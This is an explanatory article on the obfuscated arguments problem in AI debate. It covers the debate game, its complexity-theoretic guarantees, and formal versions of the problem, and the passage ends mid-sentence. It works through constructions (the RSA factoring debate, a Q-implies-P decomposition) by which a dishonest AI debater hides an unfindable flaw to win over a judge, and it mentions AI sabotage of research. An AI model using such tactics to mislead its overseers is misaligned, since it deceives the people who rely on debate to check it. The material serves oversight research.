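# Formal statements of the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

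## How debate works and what perfect debaters can settle

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge weaker than either, and the judge's verdict is the reward they train on. The obfuscated arguments problem is that a dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the wrong step. Earlier theory assumed perfect debaters, who can always find a wrong step.

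### The game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer and compete over who supports it better. After training, the developers can skip the debate and just use the answers.

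Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on vacation, in front of a judge. Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Most of what bears on the question (the beaches, the weather in February, Hawaii) never comes up. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it. Because each debater steers toward the branch that hurts the other most, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur at Go who can't understand the moves in a professional game can still count the score at the end.

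Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a more practical example. One debater writes a large change to a piece of software and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The writer then cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

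### The judge, and what counts as success

Proving theorems about human judges is hard, so theorists replace the judge with something simpler. In the 2018 paper it is any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Later papers use a judgement oracle, which answers one small yes-or-no question per query, with no assumption about how it reaches the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on this model, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and writes a plan for reviewing the literature. Most of the plan is mechanical, but one step excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. Each such decision is one query. The debaters can predict what the judge would answer, and only the queries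 actually put to the judge count as human effort.

Debaters reduce a big claim to a small question by breaking it down in steps. Alice, who makes the claim, splits it into subclaims whose answers together determine whether it is true. Bob, who challenges the claim, picks one subclaim to dispute, and Alice then splits that one too. The rule for combining the answers can be strict (the claim holds if every subclaim does) or looser. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a topic support it. With q subclaims per claim and d levels, the full tree of subclaims has q^d leaves, of which the debate reaches one.

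Counting primes illustrates the procedure. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules make her split the count, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Since the true total is six, at least one of these counts must be false, and Bob points to the upper range, which contains only two primes. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12 to 15. She claims one in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15, and he points to 14 to 15. Now she has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by three, so Alice loses. For numbers of n binary digits, the tree has 2^n leaves, but the debate takes only n rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests one number.

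A debate protocol, or set of rules, succeeds if it guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater defending a true answer can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if Alice defends a false answer, Bob has a strategy that beats her, whatever she tries. Where the rules involve chance, Li and colleagues require that he win with overwhelming probability. Both guarantees are easy to see in the prime game. If Alice's total is right, she can give the right count at every split, and Bob never has a false number to point to. If her total is wrong, every split leaves a false number in at least one half.

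### Five classes of question

Irving and colleagues used terms from complexity theory to state how much debate can settle in general. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His example is the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

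MA is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. NEXP is the exponential version of NP, where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long and the checker has exponential time to check it.

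Each of these classes contains the ones before it, but whether each is strictly larger is mostly conjecture. P versus NP was still open in December 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that the two differ at 96%, a point higher than before AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Theorists believe that P differs from PSPACE and that PSPACE differs from NEXP, but nobody has proved either. They have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. So when a theorem places debate at PSPACE and a rival method at NP, debate has an advantage only if PSPACE is larger than NP, an unproven conjecture that very few people in the field doubt.

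### Why perfect play decides PSPACE

The link between debate and PSPACE runs through formulas like this one, in which every letter stands for 0 (false) or 1 (true):

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The formula therefore means that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three brackets true. One can read this as a game in which Alice chooses values for the ∃ letters, trying to make all the brackets true, and Bob chooses values for the ∀ letters, trying to make at least one false. They move in the order of the symbols, and the judge then substitutes the three values and checks the brackets.

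Alice can win by playing x = 1 and then the opposite of whatever Bob plays. Her first move makes the first bracket true regardless of later moves. If Bob plays y = 0, the third bracket is true, and Alice makes the second true by playing z = 1. If Bob plays y = 1, the third bracket needs z = 0, so Alice plays that and wins. If she had opened with x = 0, Bob could have made the first bracket false by playing y = 0, before her last move.

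| Alice's x | Bob's y | Result if z = 0 | Result if z = 1 | Winner if Alice chooses z well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | false | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | Alice |
| 0 | 0 | false | false | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | Alice |

The formula is true, so Alice can win. If the brackets stay the same but the order changes to ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice must commit to z before Bob chooses y. Bob can then set y equal to z. If both are 0, the second bracket fails, and if both are 1, the third fails. This formula is therefore false, and Bob can win however Alice plays.

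The same holds for a formula of any length, which we can show by working backwards from the end of the game. We label each finished game with its winner, then label the earlier positions one move at a time. When Alice is to move, the position is a win for her if at least one of her moves leads to a position she wins. When Bob is to move, it is a win for her only if all of his moves lead to positions she wins. These two rules are the meanings of "there exists" and "for all", so the opening position is labelled a win for Alice exactly when the formula is true. Alice therefore has a winning strategy for every true formula (completeness), and Bob has one for every false formula (soundness).

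The last step is to turn an arbitrary PSPACE question into such a game. Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for this, but the idea is close to the prime-counting debate. A computer whose entire state fits in s bits has at most 2^s states, so if it ever finishes, it does so within 2^s steps. Alice claims that from a certain starting state the machine ends in a state that means "yes", and she names the state she says it was in halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice names the midpoint of that half, and so on. If her claim is true, naming the true midpoint makes both halves true, but if it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names. Alice's choice of a midpoint and Bob's choice of a half correspond to the alternating "there exists" and "for all" in the formula. After s rounds they are arguing about a single step of the machine, which the judge can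 check. With s = 100, the computation may run for more than 10^30 steps, but the debate takes only 100 rounds.

In the other direction, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length. It explores the tree of possible debates one path at a time, reusing the same memory for each. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. Debate with perfect play and a polynomial-time judge therefore decides exactly the questions in PSPACE. The mathematics predates the debate proposal, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to 1981 work by Chandra and others, which used different terminology.

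### What a single unchallenged answer can do

Without Bob, Alice gives an answer with whatever supporting evidence she likes, and the judge checks it. With a polynomial-time judge, this can settle the questions for which some evidence exists that the judge would accept, which is the definition of NP. Alice's computing power doesn't affect this class, because her evidence must still be short enough for the judge to read.

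In the alternating formula, evidence that Alice can win would have to cover every way Bob might play. That means two lines of play if Bob has one move, and 2^50, about a quadrillion, if he has 50. In a live debate, the judge doesn't need to see them all, because Bob will choose the line he thinks Alice can't answer. Irving and colleagues relate the number of rounds to the class of questions a judge can settle. A judge who answers alone can settle questions in P, a judge who checks one answer can settle those in NP, and each further round adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy, as long as the number of rounds is fixed. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

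An opponent is not the only way up from NP, though. A lone prover also reaches PSPACE if a randomised judge can question it over many rounds, a celebrated result from around 1990 known as IP = PSPACE. But the proof doesn't relativize, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026): it can fail once the computation is allowed to consult an arbitrary black box. A human judge modelled as an oracle is precisely such a box. The game argument for debate never looks inside the judge, so it survives the change, which seems a good reason for wanting two debaters here. (A variant of debate with cross-examination goes further, to NEXP.)

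### Where the proof uses unlimited computation

When Alice's claim is false, the proof shows that Bob has a winning reply at every turn. To find it, he needs to know which of the positions he can move to are wins, and the only method the proof supplies is backward labelling, which requires him to label everything below those positions. That means eight endings for the three-letter formula and 2^100 for a formula with 100 letters.

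The prime game has the same gap, which is easy to miss because the example used small numbers. Bob pointed to the right half each time because he knew how many primes it held. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes of up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is infeasible at n = 200. An honest Alice has the same difficulty, but a dishonest one only has to invent numbers that add up.

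Nobody has proved that search of this kind must be slow, and faster algorithms are sometimes found. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for k-SAT, which in the terms used above covers formulas with only ∃ symbols and at most k letters per bracket. It refuted a long-standing hypothesis that the running time must be fully exponential. The new running time is still far above any polynomial, and as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, let alone for formulas in which the quantifiers alternate. A fast general method would also be of limited use to debate, because if anyone could play every such game perfectly in polynomial time, P would equal PSPACE and the judge could work out the answers without any debaters.

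The 2018 paper explicitly grants its models "arbitrary computational power". It presents the complexity results only as analogies and describes practical machine learning as unlikely to reach all of PSPACE. Its one experiment was small enough for near-perfect play. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier acting as judge, which received no other input. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate, where the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. The debaters picked each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which is feasible in a six-move game.

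Later work drops the assumption, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "too-strong". The change began in earnest with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which requires that the honest debater be able to win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many. The paper gives protocols that meet this requirement, but for a narrower set of questions than PSPACE.

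## An argument can be known to be wrong without anyone knowing where

Suppose an accountant adds up 400 receipts and gets a total $30 higher than the bank statement. If she trusts the bank, she knows her total is wrong, so she must have misread at least one receipt or added wrong. But she doesn't know where the mistake is, and she has to go back through the receipts to find it.

Bob can be in the same position in a debate. If he knows that Alice's conclusion is false, he also knows, by logic alone, that her argument contains a flaw, because the conclusion would be true if every subclaim at the bottom of her tree were true and every set of subclaims supported the claim above it. He can infer this without reading the tree, however large it is. But to identify a flawed step, he may have to search up to q^d leaves, and logic doesn't guarantee him a shortcut.

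The difference doesn't matter to perfect debaters, who can check every leaf. For bounded debaters it can decide who wins, because Bob has to choose a subclaim to dispute. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, pointing out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough, however many the opponent gave. But this doesn't help Bob if he can't locate the flaw, because the judge can't check an objection that something is wrong somewhere in the argument.

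In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported encountering this problem when people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called this the obfuscated argument problem. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano's new finding was that people could create this situation in ordinary language, and that the result was hard to tell from honest argument.

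One of their rules relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, and Bob doesn't know. The rule let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which subclaim the debate went into next. Barnes explained the reasoning in an April 2021 interview with the podcast host Filan. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake gives up points a few times, reaches something clearly wrong, wins, and recovers the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps giving up points and never finds anything wrong. But an honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is also gives up points at every level, and probably ends up at a step that is correct.

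### The factoring example

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Alice falsely says it has none.

Bob can show that she is wrong without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(N−1) by any odd prime N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^220 by 221 leaves 16, so 221 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors of 221, which are 13 and 17. For a number the size of RSA-2048, it takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop does almost instantly. A few composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who restate the example, use a refinement called the Miller-Rabin test. Any number that fails that test is composite.

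Alice now needs an argument for her false claim. If a number is composite, it has a factor no larger than its square root, so she claims that nothing from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. She picks some X in that range and splits the claim in two:

1. No number from 2 to X divides N.
2. No number from X + 1 to the square root of N divides N.

RSA-2048 has only one factor in the whole range, so exactly one of these subclaims is false. The debate then proceeds like the prime-counting one until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides N.

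With 221, the range is 2 to 14, and Bob can find the 13 by trying every number. With RSA-2048, the range holds about 1.6 × 10^308 numbers. Halving it down to one number takes 1,024 rounds, so the debate is short, and the judge only has to do one division. But Bob must pick the false half every time to end at the factor. Any quick method for doing this would also be a quick method for factoring N, and no such method is public. If he guesses, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10^308. If he misses it, the judge confirms that the last number doesn't divide N, and Alice wins.

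Alice doesn't know the factor either, but she can split the range without knowing it. Barnes and Christiano specify that Alice should choose X so that the debaters think a factor is about equally likely on either side. The exact midpoint would be a poor first choice, because the two primes in an RSA number normally have the same length, which puts the smaller one in the upper half of the range. Barnes and Christiano's own version splits all possible prime factors into those below X and those above it. Because one factor of RSA-2048 lies below the square root and the other above it, in that version Bob could name a false half at the first split wherever Alice put X. Stopping the range at the square root prevents this.

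The example depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a smaller number from the same family, 896 binary digits long, which Weis found with the AI system Claude on September 19, 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Before the factors were known, Bob could have known that RSA-896 was composite and still lost this debate. Now he can win it by comparing a 135-digit factor with Alice's X at each of about 448 splits.

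RSA-2048 is roughly 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record, according to an extrapolation of the standard method on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, which listed it as unbroken on December 1, 2026. Germany's cybersecurity agency was then reviewing a claim that someone had cracked it, but there was no public evidence for the claim (Paganini, 2026, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they called for a faster move to standards built on different mathematics. So it would be unwise to treat the hardness of factoring as settled. If factoring becomes easy, Bob wins this debate, and Alice has to base her argument on another search problem.

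### Hiding a flaw with logic alone

Barnes and Christiano's other construction needs no number theory, and it works for any false claim. Let P be the claim (here P is a statement, not the complexity class). Alice picks an unrelated statement Q that is about as likely to be true as false, and supports P with two subclaims:

1. Q implies P.
2. (Q implies P) implies P.

P follows from "Q implies P" together with the statement that "Q implies P" is enough for P. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and this rule is enough to fill in the table.

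| P | Q | Q implies P | (Q implies P) implies P |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |

Suppose P is false. If Q is true, the first subclaim is an implication from a true statement to a false one, so it is false. The second subclaim is then an implication from a false statement, so it is true. If Q is false, the first subclaim is true, and the second is false because it is an implication from a true statement to P. Exactly one subclaim is false in either case, and which one depends on whether Q is true.

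Say P is "the museum opens on Mondays" and Q is "the museum had an even number of visitors last year". Bob knows that P is false because he has seen the sign on the door. But he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument without knowing whether the number of visitors was even.

Alice's subclaim "Q implies P" means "Q is false, or P is true", and her other subclaim means "Q is true, or P is true". Once we know that P is false, the first subclaim reduces to "Q is false" and the second to "Q is true". Alice has contradicted herself, so she must be wrong somewhere, but Bob can't tell from the contradiction alone whether Q is true.

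She can now split each subclaim in the same way, using a new statement R for the first and S for the second, which gives four leaves. If P is false, one of the two subclaims is true, and by the lower half of the table both leaves under it are true. The other subclaim is false, so exactly one leaf under it is false.

| Facts, given that P is false | The one false leaf |
|---|---|
| Q true, R true | R implies subclaim 1 |
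| Q true, R false | (R implies subclaim 1) implies subclaim 1 |
| Q false, S true | S implies subclaim 2 |
| Q false, S false | (S implies subclaim 2) implies subclaim 2 |

Each leaf amounts to a denial of the facts in its own row. Alice denies every possible state of affairs, one at a time, and all but one of her denials are correct. The factoring argument has the same structure, since there she denies every possible location of the factor. (Barnes and Christiano use a plainer pair at the top, "Q" and "Q implies P", and the construction above from the next level down. The count of false leaves is the same.)

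The argument carries over to any depth. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so the false claims form a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf. At depth k there are 2^k leaves, one of them false. If the extra statements are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, every leaf has a 1 in 2^k chance of being the false one. To follow the path, Bob has to know the truth of k statements, one per level, and he has a 50% chance of guessing right at each one he doesn't know. At depth 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves, and a judge who checked a thousand at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

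This construction is only an outline of a debate. In the factoring example, the judge can check any leaf by division, but here checking a leaf means finding out whether Q, R and the other statements on its path are true. If the judge could do that easily, Bob probably could too. To make the construction work in practice, Alice needs subclaims that are relevant to the question and that neither debater can easily settle. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, she picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should be strong enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something true, or she has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily from them.

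They wrote out such arguments for problems about melting icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found that nobody could tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake.

### The honest argument that looks the same

If the only problem were that Bob can't find the flaw, a rule change could let him win whenever he knows there is one. He could also state exactly what he knows, because under the 2020 rules each answer about a subclaim assumes that Alice's earlier subclaims are true. In the factoring debate, Bob can give subclaim 1 a 50% chance of being true and subclaim 2 a 0% chance if subclaim 1 is true, which means that one of them is wrong and he doesn't know which.

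But a dishonest Bob can give the same numbers when Alice is right. Barnes and Christiano's informal statement of the problem therefore describes a pair of arguments. Both are so large that a random or otherwise naive search is unlikely to find a flaw, and so delicate that a few flawed steps would make the whole argument fail. The two arguments differ as follows.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest but delicate argument |
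|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| What Alice tells the judge | A flaw is too unlikely to worry about | The same |
| What Bob tells the judge | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

For the two cases to look alike, an honest Alice must also be unable to convince the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in her argument by now. That claim may be false, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only from an intuition built up over many examples, which she can't put into a form the judge can check.

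The judge could use the bottom row of the table to tell the cases apart, but would have to check enough steps to be confident that none is wrong. When there is a single flaw, that means checking a large share of the tree. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the judge could check that many steps, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and let a checker read them. This is why they think debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA.

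Judging the leaves of the argument tree one by one is no easier. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of two honest physics arguments. With less than half of it expanded, each tree already had around 30 subclaims, and the debaters' largest disagreement over a leaf was about 100% confidence against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

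Later definitions, such as the one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), tend to keep only the obfuscated half of the pair. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an argument in which one subclaim is false and the opponent can do no better than guess at random which one.

The DeepMind wording is stricter than it needs to be, because Bob can know quite a lot about where the flaw is and still lose. Suppose he could identify the false half at each split in the factoring debate with 90% accuracy, independently of the other splits. He would do far better than someone guessing, but his chance of getting all 1,024 choices right would be only about one in 10^47.

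### Could the judge learn to recognise obfuscation?

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob argues that the number is composite by citing the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. A dishonest Alice can reply that this proof must contain a mistake which she can't find. But as Barnes told Filan, the proof isn't very long, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If nobody has found a mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to name a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. A sensible judge would notice the difference, and developers could forbid arguments that demand the solution to a famously hard problem.

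The physics arguments were harder to recognise. Barnes and Christiano consider two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. First, an obfuscated argument doesn't match the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. An honest argument may not either, because an expert often reaches an answer by intuition and shortcuts, then has to build a longer argument for a judge who lacks them. Second, obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and dependent on many steps all being right. Barnes and Christiano also mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so an argument can survive a lot of scrutiny and still be wrong.

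A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes replied that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but that feeling comes from patterns across many cases and can't be traced to a short chain of steps. She added that Alice only needs an argument that looks normal to the judge and whose flaw the expert can't explain, even if the expert isn't fooled.

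I find this reply persuasive for some subjects and less so for others, and Barnes seems to have thought along similar lines.

In the interview she said that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might seem suspicious to her, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge is likely to be in the same position on the questions where debate would be most useful.

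It was unclear at the time how often the problem would arise with trained AI systems. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, wasn't sure it would matter in practice and thought existing techniques for making models robust might deal with it, though he said he was very confused about the question. Barnes was more pessimistic, but she told Filan that her team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice.

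## Precise statements of the problem for debaters with limited computation

Barnes and Christiano's description does not specify how hard the flaw is to find, who finds it hard, or under which debate rules that difficulty decides the outcome, and a theorem needs all three to be exact. The literature contains at least four statements of the problem, most of them in prose, and a protocol can avoid the problem under one statement without avoiding it under the others.

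| Version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Search | Alice can cheaply produce a false claim with a decomposition in which nobody on a similar budget can name a false subclaim much more often than by guessing |
| Strategy | Under the rules of the debate, some cheap dishonest strategy beats every cheap honest one |
| Judging | The judge can't tell an obfuscated argument for a false claim from a delicate argument for a true one |
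| Approximation | The debate ends with a different answer from the one that judging the whole argument tree would give |

### The search version

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from much the same case as the DeepMind definition: Alice answers q subclaims, one answer is wrong, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Turning this into a full definition takes three parts:

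1. An efficient algorithm, the generator, produces a false claim, q subclaims and an answer to each. At least one answer is wrong, because correct answers would make the claim true.
2. An efficient test shows that the claim is false, so both debaters know it.
3. Any algorithm that runs for at most some fixed polynomial of the generator's running time names a wrong answer with probability at most 1/q + ε, where ε is tiny. (If k answers are wrong, guessing succeeds with probability k/q, and that replaces 1/q.)

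The probability in part 3 has to range over many claims, because any single claim has a fast finder, namely a program with the answer built in. For example, some very short program prints the smaller factor of RSA-2048, although nobody knows which one.

The factoring debate fits this definition only after a small change. If factoring is hard, Bob can't find the one false leaf, but he may still be able to identify the false half at the first split. A correct answer there would give him only about one bit of information about the factor, which he could have guessed. So for a deep tree, it makes more sense to limit Bob's ability to find a false leaf than his ability to identify a false subclaim at each level.

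Logicians study a similar task. Suppose Alice offers a proof that no assignment of true and false to some letters satisfies a certain formula, and Bob has an assignment that does. He knows that her proof contains an error. If she has written the proof out, he can check it line by line, and *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) points out that this takes only polynomial time. (TFNP is the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check.)

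The task gets harder if the proof is too long to write out and Bob has to look up lines one at a time. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) gives a construction of this kind, in which a line that asserts a contradiction usually cites an earlier line asserting the same thing. For example, line 9 might cite line 6, line 6 cite line 4, and line 4 cite an assumption that doesn't support it. Bob can check any line quickly, and he can find an invalid one by following the citations back from the end, but in a proof with 2^100 lines the chain can be far too long to follow. Finding an invalid line is at least as hard as every problem in the class PLS, and most theorists believe that some problems in PLS have no polynomial-time algorithm.

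This example does not depend on factoring, but it shows only that some of these proofs are hard to search. The search version also requires that Alice have a way to produce the hard ones using little computation.

### The strategy version

A hidden flaw matters only if the rules reward Alice for hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the simplest rules, the ones used in the prime-counting and factoring debates, naive recursive debate.

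Under these rules, Bob beats a dishonest Alice only if the debate ends on a false leaf. We can therefore use any winning Bob to find a false leaf by running him against Alice and reading off the leaf where they stop, which takes her computation plus his. If finding a false leaf requires a lot of computation, then so does winning as Bob, so the search version (applied to leaves) implies the strategy version. In a tree with one false leaf, a Bob who picks at random wins with probability 1/q^d.

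The implication can fail under other rules. In prover-estimator debate, which a later section describes, Bob states probabilities for the subclaims and can win without naming a false one. The flaw is just as hard to find, but Alice gains nothing from that difficulty. Protocol designers can therefore hope to defeat the strategy version, even though changing the rules won't make factoring easier.

### The judging version

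Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a delicate argument for a true claim, and b the probability that the judge accepts an obfuscated argument for a false one. Suppose the two debates look so similar that no check within the judge's computational limits separates them by more than δ. Then a − b ≤ δ. Completeness requires a ≥ c and soundness requires b ≤ s, for some numbers c and s, so the protocol can succeed only if c − s ≤ δ. The 2023 definition of a successful debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires c to be above one half and s below it, with a fixed gap between them. If δ is close to zero, no protocol meets this requirement on such a pair of arguments.

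For the earlier judge who checks a thousand random leaves out of about a million, δ is about 0.001. If this judge accepts 90% of the delicate true arguments, the judge will also accept at least 89.9% of the obfuscated ones. Repeating the debate a thousand times would give a good chance of finding the false leaf, but would take a million checks.

So any rule that helps Bob against obfuscated arguments also hurts an honest Alice whose argument is delicate, and the designer has to choose which mistake to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject both kinds of argument. This is safer if accepting a false claim is worse than missing a true one, but debate then can't establish a true claim when every argument Alice can find for it is delicate. Barnes and Christiano drew a similar conclusion in 2020. They thought people could trust an argument only if a random search would expose a flaw if there were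 one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong.

### The approximation version

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate won't sabotage the research it does for the developer. The developer can't check the system's answers against the truth, so the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical process, M, that would take too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and presents every path through them to simulated human judges.

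The safety case then needs two claims:

- The trained system gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed M. The perturbation is there because training only gets close to the best strategies.
- For most tasks, every slightly perturbed version of M gives true answers.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the first claim. M would expose such an argument because its judges look at every leaf, including the false one, whereas a debate follows a single path and will probably miss the false leaf.

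This version separates obfuscation from other ways debate can go wrong. Suppose Alice argues that a drug has a significant effect. In one subclaim, "significant" means that the effect is unlikely to be chance, and in another it means that patients would notice. Judges who see one leaf at a time may approve every leaf, and then both M and the debate accept a false conclusion. Since the debate matches M, a protocol that solved obfuscation wouldn't prevent this error. The sketch lists this kind of shifting definition as a danger, along with systematic errors by human judges.

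Nobody can test the comparison on the questions that matter, since that would mean running M. The sketch requires a mathematical proof instead.

### What counts as an efficient honest strategy

A theorem showing that debate avoids the problem must guarantee that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. The strength of this guarantee depends on three choices, which differ among the main protocols.

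| Soundness guarantee (an honest Bob) | Bob's computing time | Questions covered | Bob's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Absolute limit | Every question | The same against every Alice |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Relative to Alice's | Average over questions | May depend on Alice's strategy |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Depends on the depth of the tree and its sensitivity to errors | Every question | The same against every Alice |

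The 2023 definition limits only the honest debater's time, which makes it a formal version of the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2025 paper instead treats Bob's strategy as a small circuit that can call Alice's strategy as a subroutine, so his computation is a multiple of hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this change because a recursive decomposition may contain subproblems that nobody can solve, and they wanted guarantees that don't depend on how hard the subproblems are. The safety case sketch similarly allows Bob a polynomial factor more computation than Alice, which could still be a lot if the polynomial has a high degree.

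Giving Bob extra time is enough to defeat some obfuscated arguments. A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak obfuscation is common in tasks of the form "find me the best X". For example, Alice might present the cheapest flight she has found as the cheapest there is, while suspecting that a longer search would find a better one. Bob can beat her if he is allowed to search for longer, and the judge can check whether the answer changes when the other debater gets the larger budget. In the factoring debate, doubling Bob's budget doesn't help, because until he finds a factor he learns almost nothing about where it is.

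One can also limit the dishonest debater's time. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) requires guarantees only against opponents with bounded time and queries, which is a weaker requirement than the 2023 one. This strengthens the paper's impossibility result about debates meant to keep Alice's solution secret, because if no such debate can meet the weaker requirement, none can meet the stronger one. A positive result, however, is stronger if its guarantee holds against unlimited opponents.

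An average-case guarantee lets the protocol fail on a small fraction of questions. If Alice answers 99.5% of 10,000 questions correctly, 50 answers are wrong, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. They could be answers to trivial questions or to the 50 most important ones. The safety case sketch therefore covers only deployments in which a few wrong answers can't do much damage. With a guarantee for every question, the debate itself wouldn't require that restriction.

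**Order of choice.** The claim changes a lot depending on whether one honest strategy has to work against all opponents or there can be a different one for each. For example, suppose a false claim has two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can't tell which by reading them. Here, Bob beats Alice if he wins at least 90% of their debates over many questions.

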